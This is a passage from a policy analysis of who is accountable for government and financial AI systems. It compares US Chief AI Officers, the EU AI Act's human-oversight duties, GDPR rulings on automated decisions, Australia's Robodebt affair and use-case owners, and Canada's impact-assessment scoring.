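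Waivers may be scarce because officers insist on the safeguards, or because agencies rarely need waivers when they can classify a system as not high-impact or fall behind on the safeguards. A waiver requires a written finding and a report to OMB within 30 days. A determination that a system is not high-impact also requires documentation, but the CAIO has to send it to OMB only on request. Agencies must publish a summary in either case.

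The first memorandum also let agencies ask OMB for up to a year's extension of the December 2024 deadline. OMB, not the CAIO, decided whether to grant it. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, published by the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports that OMB granted extensions for 206 uses. M-25-21 has no equivalent provision.

Many agencies were also late with their compliance plans, which were due by the end of September 2025. FedScoop located about 20 plans. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy that M-25-21 also requires. Two of the nine cited that autumn's government shutdown. The problem predates the CAIOs. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI policies had ordered.

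People outside the government cannot easily count how many CAIOs hold another post, because the White House no longer lists the officers on a public website. OMB should have better records, because agencies must tell it within 30 days when an officer changes or the post becomes vacant. FedScoop found that the chief information officers of the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Housing and Urban Development were also their agencies' CAIOs. At the Office of Personnel Management, an acting officer had replaced one who left.

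At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the post of Chief AI Officer passed in June 2026 from the chief information officer to Caroline Carusone, who also directs one of the agency's programmes, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (2026). Holding a second post can help a Chief AI Officer, because a chief information officer already controls much of the technology budget and a programme director knows what the programme's staff need. But either may have little time to read other officials' classifications, and a programme director might have to review waiver requests from their own programme.

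Langevin notes that some CAIOs are career officials with staff and technical expertise, while others serve in an acting capacity or have unrelated duties as well, with limited support. M-25-21 sets no minimum for a CAIO's staff or budget. CAIOs with the same formal powers could therefore have very different chances of spotting a questionable system.

Outside auditors depend on the same records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, used agencies' inventories in a review of generative AI at 12 agencies. It left the Department of Defense out of the inventory analysis because the department is exempt from certain inventory requirements. The Brookings researchers also warn that the inventories do not cover AI used at agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group set up in 2025. A CAIO might struggle to oversee a system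 whose sponsors answer to the White House.

### Promoting AI and restraining it

Both administrations gave the CAIO the kind of conflicting duties that Thompson warned about, but the Trump administration has put more weight on promoting AI. Its case rests partly on the harm done by delay. In a release from the White House (2025), the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The White House fact sheet cites a Veterans Affairs tool that helps clinicians find growths in the lungs during cancer screening. Bad risk management can also do harm by delaying such a tool, because a veteran's cancer may go unnoticed in the meantime.

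Under the fact sheet, the officer should promote AI where the risk is lower and reduce the dangers where it is higher. Giving one officer both tasks can also make restraint more effective, because programme managers have a reason to consult someone who can help them get a tool approved. The officer may then hear about a problem while it is still easy to fix. Managers might avoid an officer who could only refuse. Technologists whom Brookings interviewed described a cautious federal culture in which senior leaders' support made it possible to expand pilots.

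These are good reasons for an officer to take part in both tasks, but weaker reasons to let the same officer grant waivers, because the two tasks then call for different decisions. An officer who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a tool has a personal interest in its launch. In a UK bank, the chief risk officer can challenge the head of lending without being responsible for how many loans the bank makes. An agency could create a similar check by requiring a second official, such as the one responsible for civil rights, to agree to any waiver.

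The few known waivers do not suggest that officers are abusing this power. The greater danger at present may be that they do not question their colleagues' classifications. Questioning them takes time and may be unpopular, and an officer whom the White House has told to champion AI has little to gain from it. OMB also publicises AI adoption. According to FedScoop, its deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said in April 2026 that over three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

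M-25-21 sets no personal penalty for a CAIO who fails to act, or for the official who signs an impact assessment. OMB can request documents and conduct periodic accountability reviews, and the agency must stop using a system that does not comply. An agency head who loses confidence in a CAIO can presumably designate someone else, and the ordinary rules on discipline for federal employees still apply. But there is no equivalent of the fines and bans that UK regulators can impose on senior managers. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a tenant who loses her rental assistance could not use it to bring a claim, though other laws might help her.

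An officer's motive to intervene therefore comes mostly from professional pride, fear of a scandal and the attitude of superiors. A CAIO who classifies a popular tool as high-impact will probably have to defend that decision within days, but if the officer lets a doubtful classification stand, nobody may ask about it until the tool has harmed someone.

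## Whom the EU AI Act makes responsible for watching a high-risk system

A US Chief AI Officer is responsible for a whole agency's use of AI. The EU's AI Act requires someone to watch each high-risk system, and that person may be a clerk who uses it every day. The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers and must give them the authority they need, but the Act does not define how much they need. EU legislators have postponed the requirement until at least December 2027.

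### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended up to July 2026, says a system's provider can make human oversight possible by building safeguards into the system or by identifying measures for the deployer, the organisation using it, to take. For example, the provider of a loan-scoring system might display the main reasons for each score and advise the bank to have a second person check refusals based on old data. *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override.

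The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
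- intervene while the system is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The Act's wording on automation bias requires little, and a provider might satisfy it with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Experiments that test whether overseers catch errors give better evidence of what such warnings achieve.

A bigger limitation is that the whole list describes the system as the provider delivers it and omits the overseer's position at work. A provider can supply a working stop button, and the deployer can still decide that only its IT director may press it.

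Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum number of overseers for any other kind of system. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. A false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second check where a mistake may harm the person most. Recital 73 also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

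### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Natural persons are human beings, not companies, so a bank cannot meet this duty by handing oversight to its vendor as a firm.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such requirement. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft against conditions in public services, objected that it paid little attention to the overseers' responsibilities. The final law goes further by describing what kind of person the overseer should be, but it leaves the deployer to decide what the overseer does day to day.

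The deployer has several other duties that could support an overseer, though it may assign them to someone else. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and, if it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. In the case of the nurse whose bank wrongly refused her a loan, someone would have had to consider whether an old address file was fit for judging loan applications.

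The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

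The duty to suspend is the closest the Act comes to requiring a person with the power to stop a system, because somebody in the organisation has to give the order. That person might be a director who learns of a fault weeks after the overseer noticed it. EU banks and insurers can meet the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign overseers.

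Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Some uses may call for a longer period, and other laws may set a different one. Logs can help an overseer reconstruct what a system did, but a record that a clerk clicked "confirm" does not show whether the clerk thought about the case.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed sensitive areas makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The nurse could learn why a bank in the EU had refused her, but the article would not entitle her to know who was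 overseeing the system.

Some deployers must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

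An outside body could ask at this point whether oversight will work, but the deployer only has to describe the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Copying the vendor's manual might therefore be enough, even if the bank gives its clerks only two minutes for each case.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act leaves open how senior the overseer must be, how much time they need and how many cases they may handle. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources. This flexibility makes sense because high-risk systems include both software that marks exams and software that sorts emergency calls, and no single rank or caseload would suit both. A small lender also may not have a senior person to spare.

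But the flexibility also lets a deployer choose the cheapest arrangement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to assume that an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. The chart does not show whether a person named on it has seen the system's mistakes or is allowed to do anything about them.

The word "authority" has the same weakness. It could mean the authority to reject one result, to stop the whole system, or both. The Act uses the plural "natural persons", so a deployer can give these powers to different people. Oversight is not necessarily bad when a clerk can reject only single results, provided the clerk reports quickly to someone who can stop the system.

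The Act also does not require the overseer's name to be public. Public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what they must submit, including the deployer's name, the name of the person who submits the entry and a summary of the fundamental-rights assessment. The person who submits the entry may have no role in overseeing the system. A private bank does not have to register its use.

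Publishing the names of junior staff could expose them to harassment, particularly when they work on benefits or policing. Publicly listing the post rather than the person would avoid that and tell an affected person which office to contact. It would also show outsiders whether a city had given the task to a director or a trainee.

EU countries may have some room to demand more than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can examine a public body's plans more strictly before it starts using a system. It also argues that they cannot make providers' duties stricter, because those duties are the same throughout the EU so that AI products can circulate freely.

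The EU's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models is more specific about resources than Article 26 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies should allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They should also provide staff, money, information and computing power to whoever holds these responsibilities. Article 26 requires only "necessary support" for the overseer of a system that decides on loans or benefits.

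### Who can be punished

The Act's fines fall on organisations. Under Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). The fines apply to "operators", which include providers and deployers but not the employees who oversee a system for them. A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system could face a fine as its deployer.

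The Act gives overseers a task without making them personally liable for it, whereas UK regulators can fine a senior manager or ban them from the industry.

This is probably fair to junior staff, since the clerk who confirmed the nurse's refusal did not set the time limit. But the executive who set it faces no personal penalty under the Act either. Any pressure on that executive has to come from inside the organisation or from other laws. When authorities set a fine, they consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures, so a bank that has equipped its overseers well might pay less.

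Public bodies may not face fines, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine them. Article 27, which requires a fundamental-rights assessment, is also missing from the list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine. Each country can set its own penalty for skipping the assessment.

### A city ranks benefit-fraud cases

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and buys an AI system that ranks them each month by how likely they are to be committing fraud. Investigators investigate the 200 highest-ranked households, and the office often suspends their payments during the investigation.

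The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The city's tool would probably count as high-risk, even if the city argued that it only chooses which files to open. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals, as this tool does.

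The city assigns oversight to a senior caseworker. Its first draft reads:

> The senior caseworker is assigned human oversight of the case-ranking system under Article 26(2) of the AI Act. She has completed the supplier's training and has experience of benefit investigations. She is authorised to disregard the system's ranking in any case and will remain alert to automation bias. The IT service desk will support her. She will report concerns about the system to the head of digital services, who will decide what action to take.

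This draft addresses each quality that Article 26(2) mentions. The caseworker is competent and trained, has some authority, and can call the service desk for support. Her manager allows her 20 hours a month for oversight, or six minutes for each of the 200 cases.

Then a local bank closes, and hundreds of honest tenants change their account details. The system treats a new bank account as a sign of fraud and moves many of these tenants to the top of the list. The caseworker notices the pattern and removes the cases she recognises, but she cannot examine the rest properly in six minutes each. Next month's list has the same fault. She reports it to the head of digital services, who has promised the city council that the system will save money and wants to wait for the supplier's next update. The office keeps suspending payments to people who have done nothing wrong.

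A second draft gives her more control:

> The senior caseworker is assigned human oversight of the case-ranking system under Article 26(2) of the AI Act. She may suspend the system immediately, without anyone's approval, and investigators will then choose cases from tip-offs and a random sample. Only the director of social services may restart the system, and must give written reasons. The senior caseworker has 30 hours a month for this work, and her manager will reduce her other cases to match. Each month she reviews 40 of the highest-ranked cases and 20 chosen at random from the rest. She receives the results of completed investigations, complaints and appeals, and the supplier must tell her about every update before it takes effect. A trained deputy has the same powers when she is away.

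She has 30 hours for 60 cases, or half an hour each. The random cases let her check whether the people at the top of the list differ from everyone else. If changed bank accounts are common in both groups but investigators find no more fraud among people who changed accounts, she has evidence that the system is treating an innocent event as suspicious. She can suspend the system that day, before the next list goes to the investigators.

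The caseworker could suspend the system for a bad reason, and some fraud would then go undetected. Investigators who chose cases by instinct might also be more biased than the software, so the draft requires them to use tip-offs and a random sample. The director can restart the system, so a mistaken suspension need not last long. The caseworker still depends on the supplier to change the model itself.

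The first draft might not survive a legal challenge. If the supplier instructs overseers to halt the system when its error rate rises, a caseworker who is not allowed to halt it arguably lacks the "necessary" authority. The city could answer that the head of digital services holds that power and that the two share oversight. No court has ruled on such an argument, since the duty does not apply yet.

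### When the human decision does not count

EU data-protection law is already in force and has a test that depends less on what an organisation writes down. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

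The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (case C-634/21). SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores when they consider loans. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

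The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the agency that did.

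The court looked beyond who formally made the decision to what actually determined the result. Although the bank had formal authority, the score had much of the real influence. But the court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly", or hold that every decision made with the help of software is automated. A loan officer who regularly overturned low scores after studying the applicants' finances would be in a different position from the clerk in the nurse's case.

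Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a public body. The Austrian employment service wanted to use software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers would make the final decision on what help each person received. A lower court had accepted that the advisers' role kept the software outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because whether Article 22 applied depended on how strongly the estimates guided the advisers in practice.

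The city's fraud ranking may not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 if it merely causes an investigator to open a file. If the office suspends payments for nearly everyone at the top of the list, a court could treat the ranking as the decision, whatever the caseworker has signed. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. If a court did treat the ranking as the decision, the city would need a law that authorised such decisions and protected the people concerned.

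In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

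These cases help the person affected more than the overseer. They allow the nurse to challenge a refusal and ask how the system reached it, but they do not require the bank to give its clerk more time. The bank does have a reason to, because it can more easily argue that a person decided if the clerk really considers each application.

### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to simplify the Act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the bill in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

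The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It sets the following dates.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, for all providers and deployers | Since February 2025, and in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27, for listed uses such as credit, hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
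| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |

The treatment of older systems could matter as much as the delay. A bank that starts using a loan-scoring system in 2027 may never have to assign an overseer under the Act, as long as the system's design does not change significantly. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to further copies of the same model, so a bank that buys an unchanged product in 2029 could also avoid the duty if the vendor first sold it in 2027. Vendors update their AI products often, which limits the exemption, but the exemption gives them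 and their customers a reason to describe updates as minor.

The city's exemption ends in 2030. If its fraud-ranking system was on the market before December 2027, the office could run it for more than two and a half years after the rules begin to apply without assigning anyone to watch it, as Article 26 would otherwise require. The GDPR would still apply.

The Act's AI-literacy duty already applies and covers staff in general. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, but until it applies, a clerk who approves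 an AI system's decisions can rely only on the weaker Article 4 duty for training under the Act.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily. Someone who thinks it gives overseers too little power could also call the changes cosmetic, because the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. It made a small change to the fundamental-rights assessment, which can now include or refer to relevant parts of the assessment that data-protection law requires.

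The Omnibus added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but set no deadline for them. Guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety laws are due by August 2027. The Commission has also asked for comments on a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Spain's national AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guideline on Article 14.

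European standards bodies are meant to turn the requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The process has been delayed and criticised. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are made, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

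For oversight, the guidelines on Article 26 may matter more than the standards, which are mainly for providers. A standard can specify how a stop control should work and what information should appear beside it. The guidelines could clarify whether a city must let its caseworker use that control, and how to work out how many cases she can reasonably review.

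## Naming an owner for each AI system: Australia, Canada and other designs

Some governments require agencies to assign an owner to each use of AI, or to get approval for it from someone whose seniority matches the risk. This places responsibility somewhere between an executive who answers for a whole department and a clerk who watches one system. Australia began requiring an owner for each use in December 2025. A few years earlier, an automated system there had caused serious harm while nobody had the specific job of making sure it was lawful.

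### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on simple arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for the year. The Department of Human Services divided that total by 26, treated the result as the person's income every fortnight, and compared it with what the person had reported.

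Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. The system would spread her wages over the whole year, calculate that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. She would have to prove it wrong with payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. If she did not reply, the department would use the averages. Staff had sometimes relied on averages before, but in 2016 the department automated the process and dropped most manual checks.

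The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and later repaid the money. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare law, had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal omitted both the averaging and the need to change the law. The commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice he received no longer mentioned a need for legislation. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading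 and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

More warnings came once the scheme was running. Tribunal members overturned debts that were based on averages, and the department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never asked for the final version.

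The Australian Public Service Commission then investigated 16 current and former officials. It announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. It attributed 12 of the breaches to Campbell and 13 to her successor, Renée Leon. Both had left the public service, so the commission could not penalise them. Leon said she had worked to end the scheme. Officials still in the public service received penalties such as demotions, fines and reprimands. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

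A named owner might have helped because two departments shared the scheme. One ran it and the other was responsible for the law, so each could treat the scheme's legality as the other's concern. An owner who had to sign a statement that the scheme was lawful would have had to get the lawyers' advice or explain why it was missing.

But naming an owner would probably not have been enough to stop the scheme. Campbell already headed the department that ran it and, according to the commission, did not lack information. An owner several grades below her would have faced the same pressure from ministers, who wanted the savings, and had less power to resist it.

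The division between the two departments still exists. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, pays benefits under laws that Social Services administers. The national audit office, ANAO, reported in 2026 that Social Services was tracking 93 cases of non-compliance with legislation. Some payments still broke the rules in ways the department had known about for several years. The auditors' examples included automating advance payments where the law does not permit it. The department has become better at finding such problems, but it still takes too long to fix some of them.

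### Australia's use-case owners

Australia's policy on government AI comes from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology. The policy binds most federal departments and agencies but exempts defence and the intelligence services. The first version, from September 2024, required each agency to choose an accountable official to implement the policy and to publish a statement about its use of AI. Version 2 took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the DTA's *Implementation* page, and adds an accountable owner for each use of AI within the policy's scope.

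The policy covers a use if, for example, a failure could cause more than insignificant harm, the AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people, or the public may deal with the AI directly without human review. It does not cover incidental uses, such as grammar checkers, or early experiments that cannot harm anyone.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability* requires the owner to make sure the use is on their agency's register, assess its likely impact, monitor it and update the assessment when necessary. The register lists the owner's name and email address, a description of the AI and its risk ratings. The agency sends the register to the DTA every six months but does not have to publish it.

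The standard gives owners these duties but no explicit power to stop the AI, and owners might not decide whether it goes into use. The impact assessment form in the Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information* distinguishes the owner from an assessing officer, who completes the assessment, and an approving officer, who has the authority to approve it. An owner could therefore be accountable for monitoring a tool that someone else approved and that only a third person can switch off.

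Agencies may also split ownership between several posts, and owners may delegate their tasks. The DTA recommends involving the technology department, which makes sense because a benefits manager may not understand the model and a technologist may not know how a wrong decision affects a claimant. But shared ownership can leave a system unchecked, as at the home insurer, where three managers each thought a colleague was checking the claims tool. The DTA advises agencies to watch for vendors' changes and suggests using contracts to obtain information about updates. If a system has two owners, the agency also has to decide which owner reads that information.

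According to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment*, a designated board or a senior executive must govern any high-risk use and receive a review of it at least every 12 months. The accountable official must also report the use to the DTA. The DTA says these reports are not meant to prevent an agency from going ahead, so they inform the centre of government without giving it a veto.

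The number of owners also depends on what an agency counts as one use. It may treat a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot as a single use or register each application separately. If it treats Copilot as a single use, it must take the precautions appropriate to the riskiest application, but one owner may be accountable for thousands of employees who use the tool for tasks as different as writing meeting minutes and drafting letters about benefits.

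Robodebt might have fallen outside this policy. The DTA uses the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which centres on systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A fixed instruction to divide a year's income by 26 arguably involves no inference. An agency could therefore name an owner for a harmless chatbot but not for a formula that wrongly bills hundreds of thousands of people.

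### How far Australian agencies have complied

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* page, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to name owners and create their registers, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with uses they already had. It is therefore too early to measure compliance with the new rules, but agencies' response to the older ones gives some indication of likely compliance.

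Agencies had to publish their first AI statements by the end of February 2025. InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* reports that almost 40% of the agencies bound by the rule missed the deadline. About six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair began searching for the statements and collected 110, some of them voluntary (*AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026). Eleven did not say that the agency had appointed an accountable official, and eight of those agencies were using AI. Another seven said there was an official but gave no post or contact details. Some of these agencies may have told the DTA who the official was without telling the public.

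The DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 agencies that it considered bound by the policy and fully compliant. One had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it. They also identified 30 other bodies that might be covered by the policy but for which they could find no statement, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs a large support programme for disabled people. In March 2026 the DTA announced that all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had published statements, and it put them on a single web page, as the researchers had recommended (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

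A published statement may still reveal little. Weatherall and colleagues found 19 statements that repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording on human review, so readers could not tell whether the public dealt with AI at all. Auditors at the ANAO also found that the statements of the largest public bodies did not describe their use of AI clearly or consistently. The policy sets no penalty for agencies that fail to comply, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce it in court.

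The Australian Taxation Office shows that naming an accountable official can change little by itself. It had given its chief data officer that role by November 2024. According to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*, auditors found no evidence that the office regularly monitored the AI models it had built and put into use. The office did not expect to finish its new monitoring arrangements until December 2026.

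Registers can also be incomplete, and no one can look up the owner of a system that is missing from the register. All 10 agencies that auditors examined in the state of New South Wales had an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

Some federal agencies have moved ahead of the deadline, according to APS AI Tracker, a website that uses AI models to summarise changes in agencies' statements. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission had a register with designated owners in place by March 2026. In February, the Department of Social Services still listed most of the policy's requirements as in development. The Australian Communications and Media Authority used to identify its accountable official as the chief information and digital officer. In June it rewrote its statement, which now reports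 the appointment of a Chief AI Officer and a power to pause or stop systems but no longer gives the accountable official's post, making it harder for outsiders to tell who that official is.

### Australia's banks and insurers

The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) applies to Australian banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. It replaced the bank regime that Oliveira and colleagues studied. Firms register directors and senior executives as accountable persons, who must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures. Thomsons' *From awareness to action* argues that AI belongs within these existing responsibilities. The regulators can disqualify an accountable person, and a firm must cut the deferred pay of one who fails to meet these obligations. The law does not impose fines on executives merely for failing to take reasonable steps.

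One of the two regulators, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), warned in October 2024 that firms were adopting AI faster than their governance was adapting. The other, APRA (2026), reached a similar conclusion in April after examining a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, and called for a "step-change" in how firms manage AI risks. MinterEllison's *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* interprets APRA's letter as a demand for clear executive ownership throughout an AI system's life.

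APRA did not propose new requirements, but said it expected firms to close the gap between the power of the technology and their ability to monitor and control it. Two regulators had now found much the same weakness, 18 months apart, in an industry where named executives were already accountable. This does not show that the regime has failed, because governance might have been worse without it, and the regime has covered insurers and superannuation trustees only since March 2025.

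### Canada's scoring system

Canada ties the seniority of the person who approves a system to the system's score on an impact assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes an assistant deputy minister responsible for each system his or her programme uses, unless the head of the department names somebody else. That person must complete the assessment before the system goes into use, publish the results and apply the safeguards the score requires. The published directive did not limit whom the department head could name. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a draft of amendments from November that year, proposed that the substitute must be a senior official.

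The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It includes systems that follow fixed rules, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. The risk answers produce a raw score, and the tool deducts 15% from it if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

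| Impact level | Score | Who must approve the system | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | No special approval | No |
| 2 | 26–50% | No special approval | No |
| 3 | 51–75% | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Yes |
| 4 | 76–100% | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Yes |

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit and, for simplicity, that the maximum raw score is 100. The system scores 12 points for its design, 8 for its algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 18 for its impact on applicants and 12 for its use of personal data, for a total of 55.

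The department has consulted few people and done little testing, so it earns only 60% of the mitigation points and gets no deduction. A score of 55% puts the system at level 3, so the deputy head must approve it and an official must make the final decision on each application.

If the department then consults more widely, tests the system for bias and sets up an appeals process, and these steps bring it to 85% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of 55, leaving 46.75. The system drops to level 2, where it needs no special approval and can decide applications by itself. The assistant deputy minister remains responsible for it.

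The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions they might otherwise skip. But a small change in the answers can remove the requirements for the deputy head's approval and a human decision, even though a wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much. Departments also answer the questions about their own projects. At level 2 and above, however, the system must undergo peer review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and outsiders can read the published assessment and challenge the answers.

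Robodebt suggests that these outside checks may matter more than the approver's rank. Campbell was a departmental secretary, the Australian equivalent of a deputy head. If Australia had used Canada's system and Robodebt had reached level 3, the approver could have been Campbell, who, according to the royal commission, knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading. An independent reviewer or a published description of the averaging would have been harder to suppress.

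### Other designs in finance and government

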